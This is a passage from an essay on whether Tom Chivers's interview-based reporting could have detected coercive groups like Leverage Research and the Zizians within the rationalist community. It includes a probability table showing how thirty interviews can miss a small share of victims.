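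Brennan also blames two virtues, acting on your beliefs and being willing to break rules to reach your goals. The Zizians are the extreme case. Brennan is convinced that they turned violent because they believed an obscure decision theory on which you should always escalate when threatened. They had argued for it for years before anyone got hurt. Brennan admits that this part is speculative, since the group has no former members to ask, and one interviewee didn't think the Zizians fitted the pattern at all.

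Despite all this, Brennan calls the wider community "remarkably functional" and says it is mostly about mutual support and summer barbecues. This supports Chivers's verdict, and it comes from someone who went looking for the worst cases. But Brennan didn't count groups or members. The main finding could also have cause and effect reversed, because people whose group is already falling apart have more reason to sit up all night talking about it.

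Talking to members can give a reporter a misleading picture of a group, as one man's experience in Black Lotus shows. He had been stuck in a dead-end job for years when Dill put him in charge of building the camp. He ran a team of a dozen people for sixteen hours a day, and he was good at it. He told Brennan that the abuse was real but the camp wasn't all bad. A reporter who met him at the time could have written a moving and truthful story about how Black Lotus had changed his life.

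### What thirty interviews can show

Chivers met people through other people, which could distort what he saw even if nobody hid anything. If a friend who works on AI offers to introduce you to some rationalists, she will think of interesting people she gets on with, and probably not of the woman who stopped coming to parties two years ago.

The people who stopped coming are hard to find, and they may not want to talk. *Post-Leverage Effects in More Detail*, an unsigned account that appears to be Curzi's, says that after its author left in 2019, the names of former friends could send her into a panic. She was afraid that talking about demons might summon them, and it took her about a year to get through a therapy session without dissociating intensely (feeling cut off from herself). When she finally tried to write down specific examples, the memories stopped her from working for three days.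 If a reporter she didn't know had called her in the summer of 2019 to ask about rationalist group houses, the reporter wouldn't have learned much.

Others had more ordinary reasons to keep quiet. Curzi reported that Anders had asked departing staff to sign an unofficial agreement not to speak badly of Leverage, which troubled a commenter on *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0*. The women who spoke to Bloomberg feared retribution. Taylor said that nobody had pressed her to sign anything, but that executives discouraged people from revealing things that would harm the "brand" of MIRI and CFAR.

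Even without any of these obstacles, a small number of interviews can easily miss a small number of victims. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reporter interviews 30 members chosen at random and that 2 percent of members are in coercive groups. Each interview has a 98 percent chance of missing them, so the chance that all 30 miss them is 0.98³⁰, or about 55 percent. The last column assumes that only half of those in coercive groups would tell a reporter about it.

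| Members in coercive groups | Chance that 30 interviews meet none of them | Chance that nobody tells the reporter |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 55% | 74% |
| 5% | 21% | 47% |
| 10% | 4% | 21% |

If 2 percent of members were affected, the reporter would need 149 interviews to have a 95 percent chance of meeting one of them. The bottom row is more favorable to Chivers, because if coercion had been common, 30 random interviews would very likely have reached somebody living with it. Reporting of this kind can therefore show whether coercion is widespread, but it can't rule out a few coercive groups.

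Chivers's interviewees were not a random sample, however. He met researchers, bloggers and people who came to meetups. These are the members most likely to be doing well, so his chance of meeting someone from a coercive group was probably lower than in the table.

### How a sympathetic reporter did find it

Laurenson's work is a good reason to doubt that Chivers was too friendly to discover anything bad. She was at least as close to her subject as he was to his. Dama was a close friend, and she gave a toast when he married Crotteau. She had come to sense "demonic" things herself and had asked Leverage's members for help with them. In *The Story Behind 'The Inside Story Of Leverage Research 1.0'* (Laurenson), she says that members including Anders began encouraging her to write in early 2021. The financial journalist David Morris, who has no fondness for Leverage, calls the result "friendly"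 in *Crying Through the Walls*.

Yet her friendly history includes the screams, the visas and an official complaint of sexual abuse against a senior member, who denies any wrongdoing. Anders told her on a video call, with tears in his eyes, that he had carried on a secret romance with a colleague while involved with another employee. He might never have told that to someone who disliked Leverage.

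Her sympathy got her access, as Chivers's did. But she was asking about one organization after it had broken up, when the staff no longer lived in its building or depended on it for a salary. She could put one former member's version to another and print both. She also had years to do it, while Chivers had less than two years for a book that was mostly about AI. Even so, Curzi declined to talk to her, as did the person who made the complaint and every funder she contacted.

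Chivers could have used some of this method without a full investigation. He could have asked everyone he met for the name of someone who had left on bad terms, and which groups they would warn a younger sister to avoid. In 2018 several people in Berkeley would surely have said Leverage. He could also have asked Brennan's question about an ordinary day, because people who would never agree that they are in a cult may still describe the ten-hour conversation over the chips. None of these questions was guaranteed to get an answer, but they would have taken little time, and he was already interviewing people.

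### Whether the offshoots count against the community

Defenders reply that you can't judge thousands of people by a handful of violent ones, particularly when the others tried to warn everyone, which members of a cult don't usually do. Ingram's *How did Rationalism lead to the creation of a murder cult?* mentions Zizians.info, an anonymous site set up after CFAR threw out LaSota and her friends for being dangerous. Read, a critic of the rationalists, also notes that several of them published warnings about LaSota because of her skill at persuasion.

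This reply is strong in the case of the Zizians, who had broken with the community's institutions and came to regard them as enemies. Blaming CFAR for the killings is like blaming a church for a sect that it expelled and that then picketed its services. But if Brennan is right that isolation makes such groups worse, the expulsion did some harm. Brennan advises rationalists to stay friends with people in a troubled group and not make them defend it, though that is a lot to ask of someone who is afraid of them.

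The reply works less well for the other cases. Nobody had expelled Leverage when it hosted the effective altruists in its living room, and Taylor was a researcher at MIRI. She wrote her account partly to answer the writer Aella, who had said that established rationalist communities have excellent norms and that things get weird only when a strong leader takes a splinter group away. Taylor thought this was definitely false. The 2018 post on Leverage took a position between them. It scored Leverage, MIRI, CFAR, several startups and other organizations by how far they could distort people's sense of reality. Leverage got about 9, and none of the others got more than about 7. These scores are one person's impression, and they support Aella's view that Leverage was worse, though a 7 is not very reassuring about the others.

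Another commenter in that discussion explained how the center of the community can be unintentionally responsible for what happens at its edge. Newcomers arrive eager to improve the world and willing to consider strange ideas. They can't tell an important member from someone who merely acts like one, so they may trust a predator because they trust the community. The commenter suggested reading out a warning at the start of every public event.

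Chivers doesn't seem to have said publicly whether the Zizian arrests changed his mind about whether the community is a cult. His fullest later comments on the community were still warm, but they date from January 2022, three months after Curzi and Taylor published their accounts and three years before the shootout in Vermont.
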